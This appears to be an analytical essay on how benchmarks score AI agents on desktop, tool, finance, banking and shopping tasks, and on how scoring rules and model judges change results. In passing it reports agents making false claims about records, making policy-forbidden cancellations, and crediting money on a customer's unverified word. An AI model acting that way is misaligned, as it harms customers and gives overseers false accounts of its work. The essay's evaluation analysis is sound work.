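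| Benchmark | Access to applications | Basis of the score | Agent and score | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Screen, for some agents also typed commands | Final state | 实在Agent, 90.2% | August |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Screen, for some agents also typed commands | Final state | GPT-6 Astra, 72.6% | September |
| MCP-Atlas | Programming interface | Statements in the answer | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 83.6% | June |
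| ThinkingBox | Programming interface | Final records | Claude Opus 5, 66.5% | Autumn |

OSWorld has 369 tasks on a real desktop system. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), the best model in the original tests solved 12.24% of them and people solved 72.36%. By June 2026, R&D World listed 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version. *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (赵, 2026), a news report, gives a 90.2% success rate on OSWorld for an agent from the Chinese company 实在智能.

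These tasks typically take a person about two minutes, while the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, reading messy receipts, tracing the order through emails and bank records, and responding to a new email that changes the task. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, completed only 20.6% of the long tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. OpenAI later reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task. That score probably also includes partial credit, so the comparable figure for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%, not 20.6%.

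MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks and 220 tools, and each task needs three to six tool calls. Scale AI, the company that runs it, reported 44.5% for GPT-5 at launch and later 62.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. The top score has since reached 83.6%, but the latest scores are not comparable with the early ones because Scale AI changed the rules in April 2026. It upgraded the judge, added retries after temporary tool errors, and replaced the 20-turn limit with a limit of 100 tool calls. CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* (2026) also reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash's 83.6% and Claude Fable 5's 83.3% come from different harnesses.

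Longer tasks are hard through a programming interface too. Toolathlon checks each task with its own script. When the benchmark launched in 2025, the highest-scoring model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 38.6% of the tasks, with about 20 rounds of tool calls per task.

MCP-Atlas grades the statements in an agent's answer, and Li, Ko and colleagues list it in their comparison of benchmarks as having no check for side effects. It therefore tests whether agents can find information with tools more than whether they can change records safely. For this reason, scores of 90.2% on OSWorld and 83.6% on MCP-Atlas don't show that agents handle screens better than programming interfaces.

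OSWorld scores don't always measure use of the screen. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) shows that some published results allow typed commands as well as clicks, and that step limits differ. An agent might edit a spreadsheet with a short script instead of through the interface, and a check of the final file wouldn't show which it used. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), an opinion piece from a start-up, argues that agents mostly avoid the interface in this way. A user who only wants the finished spreadsheet may not mind, but the score is then a poor predictor of how well agents will use software they can reach only through the screen.

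A fair comparison would keep the task, the starting records and the state check the same and change only how agents access the records. For example, in ThinkingBox's quiet-room task, a tester could give one group of agents the booking tools and another group a web page that shows the same bookings.

### Seeing, planning or knowing the application

Different mistakes by an agent can produce the same final document. Suppose an agent has to edit a contract on screen so that a colleague can see every change, but it returns a document with no changes marked. It may have misread an icon, clicked just beside it, turned on change tracking only after editing the text, or not known that the word processor can track changes.

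*OSReward* (2026) sorts on-screen failures into four main types. Perception errors include misread text and overlooked pop-ups. In action errors, the agent chooses the right button but gets the coordinates or keystroke wrong. In memory errors, it loses track of earlier information. Reasoning-and-planning errors include both bad plans and missing knowledge of the software, so a count of them doesn't show whether an agent plans badly or doesn't know the application.

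The strongest agents no longer seem to fail mainly because they can't find things on the screen. MindStudio, a software company, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right element on a screen. The score rose from 76.9% for Sol to 92.7% for Astra, so misses fell by about two thirds. On OSWorld 2.0, the gap to a perfect score fell by only a fifth, from 34.3 points to 27.4. If most of the lost points had come from missed elements, the gap should have fallen much further. This is only a rough test, because the two models also differ in other ways.

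*OSWorld 2.0* similarly found that agents carried out single actions well but forgot stated constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and identifies click mistakes and irrelevant actions as important ways models still fail. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this benchmark and 83.4% on OSWorld. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that its OSWorld successes were false, because an agent may reach the right final state without completing some of the expected subgoals.

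Many mistakes can't be classed simply as errors of seeing, planning or knowledge. *EgoUseBench* (2026) analysed 604 failed runs by four models on websites. In ordinary computer use, 90.2% of the failures came from failing to match the user's description to a suitable item on the site. An agent that puts the wrong jacket in the basket may have misread the picture or misunderstood the description, and this category covers both errors.

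Testers can learn more about why an agent fails by helping it with one thing at a time. In τ²-bench, Barres, Dong and colleagues gave agents the correct sequence of tool calls, so the agents had little planning left to do and mainly had to guide the customer. In the contract example, a tester could give the agent a correct plan, a page from the word processor's manual, or an exact list of the buttons and their positions. If only the list helps, the agent probably had trouble identifying or locating the buttons on the screen. An agent may also need two kinds of help at once, because a perfect list of buttons is of little use to an agent that also needs an explanation of what "Track Changes" does.

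## Financial tasks: looking up, advising and moving money

The requests in the "financial transactions" area of ToolEyes are for financial information or advice, not for transactions, so a high score there is no evidence that an agent can safely pay a bill.

Financial tasks differ in what an agent has to do and in what happens when it makes a mistake:

| Task | Example | Success | Who bears an error | Can it be undone? |
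|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a figure | Yesterday's closing price for Netflix | The right figure for the right company and date | Anyone who relies on the figure | Yes, until somebody acts on it |
| Analysing or advising | Whether a fund suits someone retiring in five years | Sound reasoning from correct figures, often with several acceptable answers | The client who follows the advice, and perhaps the firm that gave it | The advice can, but not always the losses |
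| Moving money | Paying a plumber's $500 invoice | One authorised payment of the right amount to the right party | The payer, at least at first | Only if the recipient, the shop or the bank returns the money |

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FinToolBench*, make almost the same division when they label financial tools as informational, advisory or transactional.

Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reports that it is not yet clear who is legally liable for the loss when an agent makes a rogue purchase or commits fraud.

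### Tests in which no money moves

Most finance benchmarks for agents test looking up and analysing. One example is LiveSearch, with its daily changing market figures. Another is the Finance Agent Benchmark, which tests the work of a junior analyst. Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025), in *Finance Agent Benchmark*, present 537 questions written by finance professionals, which an agent can answer from the reports that companies file with the US stock market regulator. The questions fall into nine categories, at three levels of difficulty:

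| Level | Categories | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Finding numbers, finding descriptions, simple calculations | 282 | Salesforce's revenue in one quarter |
| Medium | Complex retrieval, adjusted figures, results against forecasts | 141 | How far Lam Research beat or missed its own revenue forecasts in 2024 |
| Hard | Trends, financial modelling, market analysis | 114 | How much Amazon could spend on buying other companies |

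The agent can search the web and the regulator's database, save pages and reread them. A model judge checks whether the agent's answer includes each main point of the expert's answer and whether anything in it contradicts the expert's answer.

The hard questions take more than search. On the Amazon question, an agent can find every figure, do the arithmetic correctly and still give the wrong answer because it used a different convention for existing debt. The question defines spending power as cash and short-term investments plus borrowing of up to twice the company's yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). A company with $100 billion in cash and short-term investments and EBITDA of $120 billion would have $340 billion in spending power. But if it already owes $50 billion and the analyst counts this towards the borrowing limit, the answer is $290 billion.

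In the original 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 came first with 46.8%, a score that weights all nine categories equally. If every question counts equally instead, easy questions make up more than half of the score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning leads o3 by 52.0% to 51.4%. Under both weightings, the gap between the two models is smaller than the standard error of about 2 points, so the results don't show which model was better.

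Scores have risen since then. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* with 64.37%. In June, Gemini 3.5 Flash led Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* with 57.86%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 56.31%. The two versions are different tests, so the lower top score doesn't mean that agents got worse. Version 2 gives partial credit, and without it every model scored below 46%. According to Vals AI, models handle simple retrieval but are unreliable on multi-step work that depends on precise numbers and industry conventions.

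A correct answer can still come from an unsuitable source. If a user asks for the current exchange rate and the agent fetches a rate that is updated once a day, the call works and the number looks plausible, but it may be hours old. FinToolBench tests for this with 295 questions and 760 working tools, mostly sources of market data. Each tool has three labels, and the scorer compares them with what the question needs:

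- **Timeliness:** how often the tool's data changes, from real time to never.
- **Intent:** whether the tool informs, advises or carries out a transaction.
- **Regulatory area:** which market the tool belongs to, so that an agent doesn't use a stock market tool for a question about cryptocurrency.

Lu and colleagues report how often an agent's calls break each of these rules, separately from whether the calls work. The intent check is the most relevant to payments, because it penalises an agent that is asked a question and carries out a transaction nobody requested. However, the questions come from two existing finance collections, so a correct run ends with an answer and moves no money. The check can therefore detect unauthorised use of a payment tool, but it doesn't test whether the agent would pay the right amount when it has permission.

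*FinMCP-Bench* scores only which tools an agent calls. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) started from 10,000 logged conversations with the assistant in a Chinese investment app. They kept only conversations in which the assistant had solved the user's problem, so the benchmark omits requests that the assistant couldn't handle. They then used a language model to write longer tasks based on the logs. The benchmark has 145 tasks that need one tool, 249 that need several tools to answer one message, and 219 conversations with several messages.

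The scorer compares the tools the agent called with a reference list. Recall is the share of the listed tools that the agent called, and precision is the share of the tools it called that are on the list. An exact match also requires the tools to be grouped and ordered as in the reference. Zhu, Tian and colleagues don't score the final answers, because requests for financial advice rarely have a single correct answer. The scores also ignore the arguments passed to the tools, so an agent loses no points for looking up the wrong fund with the right tool.

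All six models tested date from 2025. The largest, Qwen3-235B, matched the reference exactly on 60.0% of the single-tool tasks, 10.6% of the multi-tool tasks and 3.1% of the conversations. The multi-tool tasks average 5.7 steps, and a model that gets each step right 60% of the time would complete 5.7 steps in a row about 5% of the time (0.6^5.7). The drop from 60.0% to 10.6% therefore doesn't show that the model chose tools less accurately when it needed several.

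On FinMCP-Bench's single-tool tasks, Qwen3-235B had a recall of 83% and a precision of 56%, so it called about 1.5 tools per task (83/56) when it needed one. An unnecessary call does little harm when the tool fetches a share price, but an unnecessary call to a payment tool can make a second payment. No part of the benchmark's score depends on money moving, so both errors lower precision equally.

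In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) score the whole sequence of tool calls as well as the answer. They tested 13 models on 800 requests with 247 tools, all of which fetch data from a financial information service. They use rules to calculate three of the nine scores, which reward choosing the right tools, taking few steps and not repeating calls. A model judge gives the other six on a scale from 1 to 5, including scores for how well the agent used what it found and whether its answer was correct.

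Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an overall score of 0.788. It scored 0.896 for choosing tools but only 2.65 out of 5 for correct answers, where GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 3.00. Agents therefore often fetched the right data and then used it badly. In LiveSearch, agents similarly found relevant pages but chose a figure with the wrong definition.

The overall score hides part of this problem. Cao and colleagues average all nine scores after dividing the judge's marks by 5, so even the lowest mark adds 0.2. The small model Qwen-3.5-9B got perfect scores for taking few steps and not repeating itself, apparently because it hardly called any tools. An agent that did nothing useful could score:

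(0 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.2) / 9 = 0.36

Qwen-3.5-9B's overall score of 0.412 is therefore barely better than doing nothing. The top scores may also be slightly too high, because GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the reference runs and were also tested, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took second place. Financial experts reviewed the reference runs, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

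### A simulated bank

τ³-Banking is one of the few benchmarks that let an agent change a customer's account, in this case at a simulated bank. It is part of τ³-Bench, the latest version of τ-bench from the software company Sierra. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the 97 tasks in τ³-Banking, in which a simulated customer wants to open an account, replace a card, dispute a charge or claim a bonus.

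The bank's rules are spread over 698 documents, and a task requires about 19 of them on average. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 are mentioned only in the documents, so the agent has to find and read the right page before it can use one. The score comes from checking the state of the bank's database, and according to *Learning on the Job* (2026), only one task also needs a model judge.

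In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card. The rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead, so an agent that freezes the card fails. In another, the customer wants to dispute a charge and raise their credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is open. The agent has to notice this and do the steps in an order that works.

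In March 2026, GPT-5.2 had the best result, solving 25.5% of the tasks in a single attempt. No model solved more than 13.4% of the tasks in all four attempts. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score rose only to 39.7%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.5. Poor search therefore explains some of the failures, but agents also misapplied rules they had been given. The simulated customers caused few of the failures, as they made serious mistakes in only 4 of 194 checked runs.

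Newer models do much better. Sierra later reported that scores could still improve by about 63 points, which implies a top score near 37%. On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The gap between first and third place is less than one of the 97 tasks, so these results don't establish how the three models rank.

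Every failed task counts the same in the score, however much money the mistake would cost. Shi and colleagues sorted the failed runs by cause. In about 14.5% of them, the agent misjudged how the bank's products work together, for example by recommending a savings account with an attractive bonus when another account paid more interest overall. In about 4%, the agent believed something the customer said without checking it. One customer claimed that the bank had approved all her disputes and asked for the money. Many agents credited her account, even though the bank's system still listed a dispute as under review. The first, more common kind of mistake might cost a customer a few dollars in interest, while the second gives away the bank's money.

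### An office without payments and a shop without a checkout

Two other tests come close to moving money. *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025), a master's thesis, tested an agent as an assistant in a simulated wealth-management office. The tasks, none of which involved payments, included calculating a client's net worth, checking the proportions of a portfolio and preparing a year-end summary. A program then checked whether the right file was in the right place with the right numbers.

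Each of the 12 tasks has two versions, which differ in autonomy, meaning how much the agent has to work out for itself. The low-autonomy version specifies things such as where the files are and what format the result should have. Agents generally completed more of the work with these clearer instructions, at similar cost. Milsom concludes that finding files and delivering results in the right form limited the agent more than arithmetic did. But the study is small and mainly used one agent, so this may not hold for others.

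For payments, the same comparison would be between "pay the plumber" and "pay $500 to this account for this invoice". The second instruction should prevent many mistakes, but only because the user has already looked up the amount and the account. An agent tested only with such instructions might do badly when it has to find those details itself.

Visa (2026) published a test of shopping agents on November 5, 2026. It tested 22 models from 12 companies on 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television, a laptop or a personal care appliance. Each model tried every task three times, for 990 runs in total. A simulated customer mentions some requirements and reveals others only in conversation. For example, a customer buying a television might mention a relative's favourite brand but not the budget or the child's games console. To pass, the agent has to uncover every requirement and then buy a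 suitable product, or buy nothing if none is suitable.

The agents failed 42.8% of the runs. The two best models each passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. According to Roberts, a Gemini agent from Google and a Muse agent from Meta shared first place, a Claude agent came third with 76%, and the best-placed OpenAI agent he mentions came sixth with 64%. A later report by 蘇 (2026), in *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*, gives a failure rate of 43.4%, a difference of about six runs.

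Visa also found that the five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of runs, while the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. An agent can't pass without uncovering every requirement, so the scoring rule guarantees some link between uncovering requirements and passing. This makes the gap weaker evidence for the value of asking questions than it seems.

It matters more to a buyer that 54% of the failed runs, or about 230 of all 990 runs (23%), still ended in a purchase. Not all of these purchases were bad, because an agent also fails if it picks a suitable television without asking about the games console. The announcement gives the 54% figure only for all models together. The two leaders each failed 8 of their 45 runs, but one could have bought an unsuitable product in all eight while the other bought nothing.

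Visa has a commercial interest in these results because it sells services for purchases by agents, called Visa Intelligent Commerce. Its announcement presents these services as an answer to low public trust. In a survey for Visa, 23% of US consumers trusted AI to handle payments for them, and 61% did when Visa secured the transaction. A high failure rate therefore helps Visa's marketing, although it could also put people off shopping with agents. Anyone can watch recordings of the runs and try the test, which makes the results easier to check. The test stops before checkout, so a pass shows only that an agent chose well. Visa plans to add payment and order placement later.

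Milsom describes InvestorBench, a 2024 benchmark that tests agents' decisions about trading shares or cryptocurrencies in various market scenarios. Results are harder to interpret for trades than for payments, because a sensible purchase can lose money the next day and a reckless one can make a profit. A test would need many trades in different markets to separate skill from luck. Even then, good trading decisions don't show that an agent would correctly order 100 shares instead of 1,000.

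### Two agents that both succeed 95% of the time

Suppose two agents each handle 100 payments of $500, and each completes 95 of them correctly. Agent A stops on the other five and tells the user that it couldn't finish. Agent B sends the other five to the wrong party, and nobody gets the money back. A person can make a missing payment by hand in ten minutes, which costs $5 of their time. The table adds a more cautious agent, C, and a user who makes all the payments by hand:

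| | Correct | Stopped | Wrong party | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95 | 5 | 0 | 5 × $5 = $25 |
| Agent B | 95 | 0 | 5 | 5 × ($500 + $5) = $2,525 |
| Agent C | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20 × $5 = $100 |
| No agent | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 × $5 = $500 |

Each of B's mistakes costs $505 because the user loses $500 and still has to pay the right party. B has the same success rate as A but loses about 100 times as much money. It also loses 25 times as much as C, which has a much lower success rate. The user would be better off without B, since making all the payments by hand costs only $500.

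The reason is visible in the formulas. If s is the share of payments on which an agent stops and w is the share it sends to the wrong party, then:

success rate = 1 − s − w

average loss per payment = s × $5 + w × $505

The success rate depends only on the sum of s and w, while the loss depends mostly on w. At a 95% success rate, the sum is 5%, and the loss can be anywhere from $25 to $2,525 per 100 payments. If B never stops, it has to get about 99% of payments right to be cheaper than doing them by hand, and 99.95% to match A's loss.

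These numbers depend on the assumptions, but the conclusion holds under some large changes to them. If the bank recovers four of B's five wrong payments, B still loses $525, not counting the time spent getting the money back. Stopping can also cost money, for example if a late tax payment leads to a $200 penalty. But a payment to the wrong party also leaves the tax unpaid, so B incurs the same penalty on top of its other losses.

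A's advantage depends on it telling the user that it stopped. If it says it paid when it didn't, the user won't pay by hand and may learn of the problem only when a penalty arrives. Agents in ThinkingBox made similar false claims about other records. A score should therefore count unreported stops separately.

### What a transaction score would need

A test of payments should include tasks that tempt the agent into each kind of expensive mistake. Suppose the user has received a $500 invoice from a plumber:

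| What to check | Test case | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The user asks only how much she owes | The agent pays the invoice |
| Amount | She has already paid a $100 deposit | The agent pays $500 instead of $400 |
| Recipient | Two plumbers in her contacts have similar names | The agent pays the other plumber |
| Duplicate payment | The payment goes through, but the confirmation doesn't arrive | The agent pays again |
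| Correct refusal | An email asks her to send the money to a new account, and nothing confirms the change | The agent pays into the new account |

Existing tests cover parts of this list. FinToolBench's intent labels address authority, but they apply to whole tools, not to particular amounts or recipients. Visa's test includes cases where the agent should buy nothing. τ³-Banking includes requests that the agent should refuse, and its comparison of the final database would catch a wrong amount, a wrong account or a second credit. But it scores each of these errors as zero, the same as an agent that does nothing.

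Some scoring rules miss duplicates. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the US bank Capital One, tests agents on simulated bookings of flights, hotels, cruises and similar services. The simulated customers' profiles include payment details. A run passes if it contains every expected tool call, with every expected argument and the same results. As written, this rule does not penalize additional calls, so an agent that books the right hotel room and then a second one can still pass.

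The best of the 12 models, Gemma4-31B-IT, passed all three attempts 41.1% of the time, compared with 34.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.0% for GPT-5.4. These figures measure how consistently the agents made the necessary calls, but not how often a customer would have paid twice. Winata and colleagues also report precision-based scores, which fall when an agent makes extra calls, but those scores treat a second hotel search the same as a second hotel booking.

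Correct refusals need their own score because an agent can get them all by refusing every task. If half the tasks call for a payment and half for a refusal, an agent that never pays scores 50% overall, but separate scores would show 0% for payments and 100% for refusals. Low losses can also mislead, since an agent that makes no payments never pays the wrong person. The test should therefore compare each agent's losses with the cost of doing the work by hand, as the table of agents does.

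A single figure for losses would still depend on costs that the tester has to assume. A $500 mistake is minor for a large company but may make someone else miss a rent payment. Publishing the counts behind the figure would be more useful: correct payments, reported stops, unreported stops, wrong amounts, wrong recipients, duplicates and wrongful refusals, along with the total amount sent in error. Readers could then apply their own costs. Some leaderboards have begun to separate such measures. For example, Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks of τ-bench has columns for consistency, predictability, robustness and safety as well as accuracy.

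### Why testers use simulated money

Still, simulated money may be the only safe way to test payments at scale, because showing that mistakes are rare takes thousands of payments. If an agent makes n payments without sending any to the wrong party, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 100 clean payments, the rate could be 3%, which would cost about $1,500 per 100 payments in the example. Showing that an agent's rate is below 0.05%, the level at which B matches A, takes about 6,000 clean payments. If the money were real, an agent like B, which sends 5% of payments to the wrong party, would misdirect $150,000 during such a test.

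Simulation also lets testers give every agent the same trap, such as a missing confirmation, and include fraud attempts without risking anyone's savings.

Although this reply justifies using simulated money, it doesn't justify reporting only a success rate. A simulated bank records the amount and recipient of every transfer, so the scorer can add up the misdirected money as easily as it can mark a task as failed.

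Small tests with real money are possible too. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents had made live purchases from independent European merchants, within limits set by the cardholders. If a tester caps each payment at $1, 300 wrong payments cost at most $300. However, such a test would not trigger the checks that banks apply only to large payments, and an agent might handle a $1 payment less carefully than a $500 one.

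Live payments can also reveal problems that a simulation's builders didn't think to include, such as a shop that changes its checkout page, a bank that blocks an unusual purchase or a recipient who refuses to return money. A tester could use simulation to measure how often an agent makes each kind of mistake, then run a smaller number of capped live payments to see whether the rates are similar. If an agent duplicates one simulated payment in a thousand but one live payment in fifty, the simulation is missing something that causes duplicates.

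## What counts as success, and how scoring rules change the number

In the payments example, two agents with the same success rate did very different amounts of harm. Work of the same quality can also get different scores, because benchmarks tend to use different scoring rules for different areas.

| Area | Benchmark | What the scorer looks at | What one mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | BrowseComp | The final answer, against a gold answer | The whole task |
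| Personal life | VitaBench | The run, against a rubric | The whole task |
| Personal life | LifeSearch | The report, against a rubric | Part of the marks |
| Applications | τ-bench | The final records and the facts given to the customer | The whole task |
| Finance | FinTrace | The tool calls and the answer | Part of the marks |

Scoring rules differ because a search produces text, while a booking changes a record. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists text matching and model judges as the usual methods for information tasks, and a comparison of final states for tasks that change records. If an agent scores 80% on search and 60% on applications, some of the gap may therefore come from the different scoring rules.

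### One run under seven rules

Suppose a user asks an agent to move her to whichever of two phone plans is cheaper for her and tell her how much she will save in a year. The agent switches her to the right plan and correctly reports a saving of £96. But it also adds handset insurance she didn't ask for, and it doesn't mention that the new plan ties her in for two years. The agent meets eight of the ten criteria in the task's rubric.

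| Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Gold answer of £96 | Pass |
| Expected tool calls, with extra calls allowed | Pass |
| Expected tool calls and no others | Fail |
| Check of one field, the customer's plan | Pass |
| Comparison of all records | Fail |
| Rubric, average over the criteria | 80% |
| Rubric, all criteria required | Fail |

If a benchmark graded search tasks against a gold answer and application tasks by comparing all records, an agent that always worked like this would score 100% in search and 0% in applications. Checking the gold answer is enough for a user who only wanted to know the saving, but comparing all records matters to a user who has to pay for the insurance.

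### Averages and all-or-nothing scores

The last two rows of the table use the same ten criteria and differ only in how they combine them. Suppose an agent meets each criterion 95% of the time. Its average score is 95%. If a task counts only when the agent meets all ten criteria, and its misses are independent of each other, the score is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The effect depends on the number of criteria:

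| Chance of meeting each criterion | 5 criteria | 10 criteria | 20 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

An all-or-nothing rule therefore exaggerates some differences between agents. With ten criteria per task, an agent that meets 90% of them and one that meets 95% are 5 points apart in average marks but 25 points apart in tasks passed. Extra criteria can also lower an area's score, as can the extra steps in VitaBench's travel tasks. The agent that meets 95% of criteria passes 77% of tasks with five criteria each, but only 36% of tasks with twenty.

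Misses are rarely independent, however. An agent that looks up the wrong customer may fail every criterion that follows. If the 95% agent misses all ten criteria on one task in twenty and none on the others, its average and all-or-nothing scores are both 95%. If no task contains more than one miss, half of the tasks contain one, and its all-or-nothing score is 50%. An agent that averages 95% on tasks with ten criteria can therefore have an all-or-nothing score anywhere from 50% to 95%.

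OmniaBench counts a task as a success only if the agent meets every rubric item, and tasks have about ten items on average. Claude-Sonnet-5 succeeded on 58.54% of tasks, which would mean it met about 95% of items if misses were independent. The results for different kinds of task don't fit that assumption well. *OmniaBench* reports an average of 5.8 items for scheduling and optimisation tasks, 9.0 for tasks with a simulated user and 13.0 for tasks with a single request. At the same rate per item, the success rates would be about 73%, 62% and 50%. Claude-Sonnet-5 actually scored 56.7%, 57.3% and 60.5%, so either its misses tend to occur in the same tasks or the items in the longer rubrics are easier.

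The choice between all-or-nothing scoring and averaging the criteria depends on whether a partly finished task is useful. A comparison of three fridges that omits one energy rating still helps the buyer, but a train ticket with the right route, class and price is useless if the date is wrong. All-or-nothing scoring can fail a task over a trivial criterion, while averaging can give the ticket with the wrong date 90%. A rubric could avoid both problems by requiring the essential criteria and averaging the rest.

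The choice of scoring rule can affect a score more than the choice of model. Giving partial credit more than doubled Claude Opus 4.8's score on the long desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0.

### Four ways of marking the same 2,160 runs

The phone-plan run is invented, but a study from November 2026 applied several scoring methods to real ones. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, used 50 airline tasks and 40 shop tasks from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark with simulated customers. Two agents, built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, attempted each task three times under four conditions, which makes 2,160 runs. Four evaluators then marked every run:

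- **The built-in score** compares the final records and the required actions with the correct ones.
- **A model judge**, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls. It sees neither the correct outcome nor the company's policy, much like a judge in a deployed service.
- **A judge with the policy** is the same model with the full policy document added.
- **A write check** compares two facts, whether the task called for any change to the records and whether the agent made one. It needs no model.

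To find out which evaluator was right, two people labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict. For each run, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether its decision to change the records or leave them alone was correct. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with them, weighted to represent all 2,160 runs. The pass rates are calculated from the published counts.

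| Evaluator | Runs passed | Agreement on the task | Agreement on policy | Agreement on the decision to change records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in score | 53% | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Model judge | 96% | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Judge with the policy | – | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Write check | 77% | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Passing every run | 100% | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

The same runs therefore have a success rate of 53%, 77% or 96%, depending on the scoring rule. The model judge and the built-in score agreed on only 56.2% of them. Of the 946 runs on which they differed, 929 passed only under the judge and 17 only under the built-in score.

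The human labels show that the judge was usually the one in error. By these figures, it passed about 97% of the runs in which the agent had handled the request correctly and about 92% of those in which it hadn't, so its verdict barely distinguished the two. The built-in score also made mistakes, wrongly failing 11.2% of all runs and wrongly passing 7.0%.

None of the four evaluators judged policy compliance better than a rule that passes everything. The two annotators also found it difficult, agreeing on 65% of the runs at first and 74% after meeting to clarify the criterion.

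In one typical failure, a customer asked an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run. The judge passed all 11 such forbidden changes in the labelled sample when it read a shortened conversation, and 10 of them when it could read the whole conversation.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11. Adding the policy document made this judge stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad ones. It then passed none of the 11, but it failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered fully correct, up from 11 without the document.

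The write check caught all 11 forbidden changes, but the definition of a forbidden change nearly guarantees that. A run counted as one only if the agent changed records in a task that called for no change, which is what the check looks for. A fairer comparison uses all 53 runs in which the annotators rejected the agent's decision. The built-in score caught 40 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the write check caught 24. In most of the runs the write check missed, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

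Im also tested safeguards that act before a change takes effect. In three of the four conditions, a second model reviewed each proposed change. In the weakest version, it only recorded its objections; in the next, it sent the agent back to try again; and in the strongest, it could stop the run. Without safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of runs, and even the strongest version didn't reduce this rate significantly. In one run, the reviewer rejected a valid request because it couldn't confirm the status of an order. The status began at character 950 of a tool result, but the software passed on only the first 800 characters.

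The two agents date from April 2025, and stronger ones may fail differently. Im and a colleague labelled the runs, though they worked independently. The sample is also small for its rarest and most harmful failures. These limits affect the exact percentages more than the main result, because a gap between 53% and 96% on the same runs is much too large for labelling errors in 120 of them to explain.

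### Consistent scores and correct scores

When the judge marked the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. Its agreement with people on whether the agent had done the task was 58.4%. The first figure measures consistency, while the second concerns validity, or whether the judge measured the right thing, which high consistency doesn't guarantee.

Caban, whose paper dates from August 2026, tries to work out how much validity a benchmark loses in total. A score depends on the tasks, the simulated user and the marking, and a fault at any stage affects whatever comes after it. If each stage keeps a share V of the valid signal, then:

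V_total ≤ V_tasks × V_user × V_marking

If a benchmark loses 30% at the first stage, 20% of the remainder at the second and 25% of what is then left at the third, it keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. Looking only at the worst stage would give an estimate of 70%.

Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, which assumes that faults at different stages are unrelated. The rule can't be used to correct scores, because a lenient judge raises a score while an impossible task lowers it, and the two errors can partly cancel out. An 80% score on this benchmark therefore doesn't mean that the agent's "real" score is 34%.

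The estimates for actual benchmarks are rougher still. Caban gives τ-bench's shop tasks a factor of 0.62 for the tasks and 0.88 for the simulated user. The 0.62 comes from a fault that affects 38% of the airline tasks but only 6% of the shop tasks. Using the shop figure raises the task factor to 0.94 and the product of the two factors from 0.55 to 0.83. The 0.88 is based on speakers of Standard American English. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, it is 0.80, because simulated customers predicted their results less well.

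The third factor is missing for every benchmark in Caban's table. He would measure it by how well the marker agrees with an independent human reference, and no one has published that figure for these benchmarks. Three of the four use fixed rules, which give the same answer the same mark every time but can still be wrong. Caban's example is a rule that looks for the word "Paris" in an answer about the capital of France, and so passes an answer that says Paris is not the capital.

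Agreement between markers is also easy to overrate, since they sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two people mark every item:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

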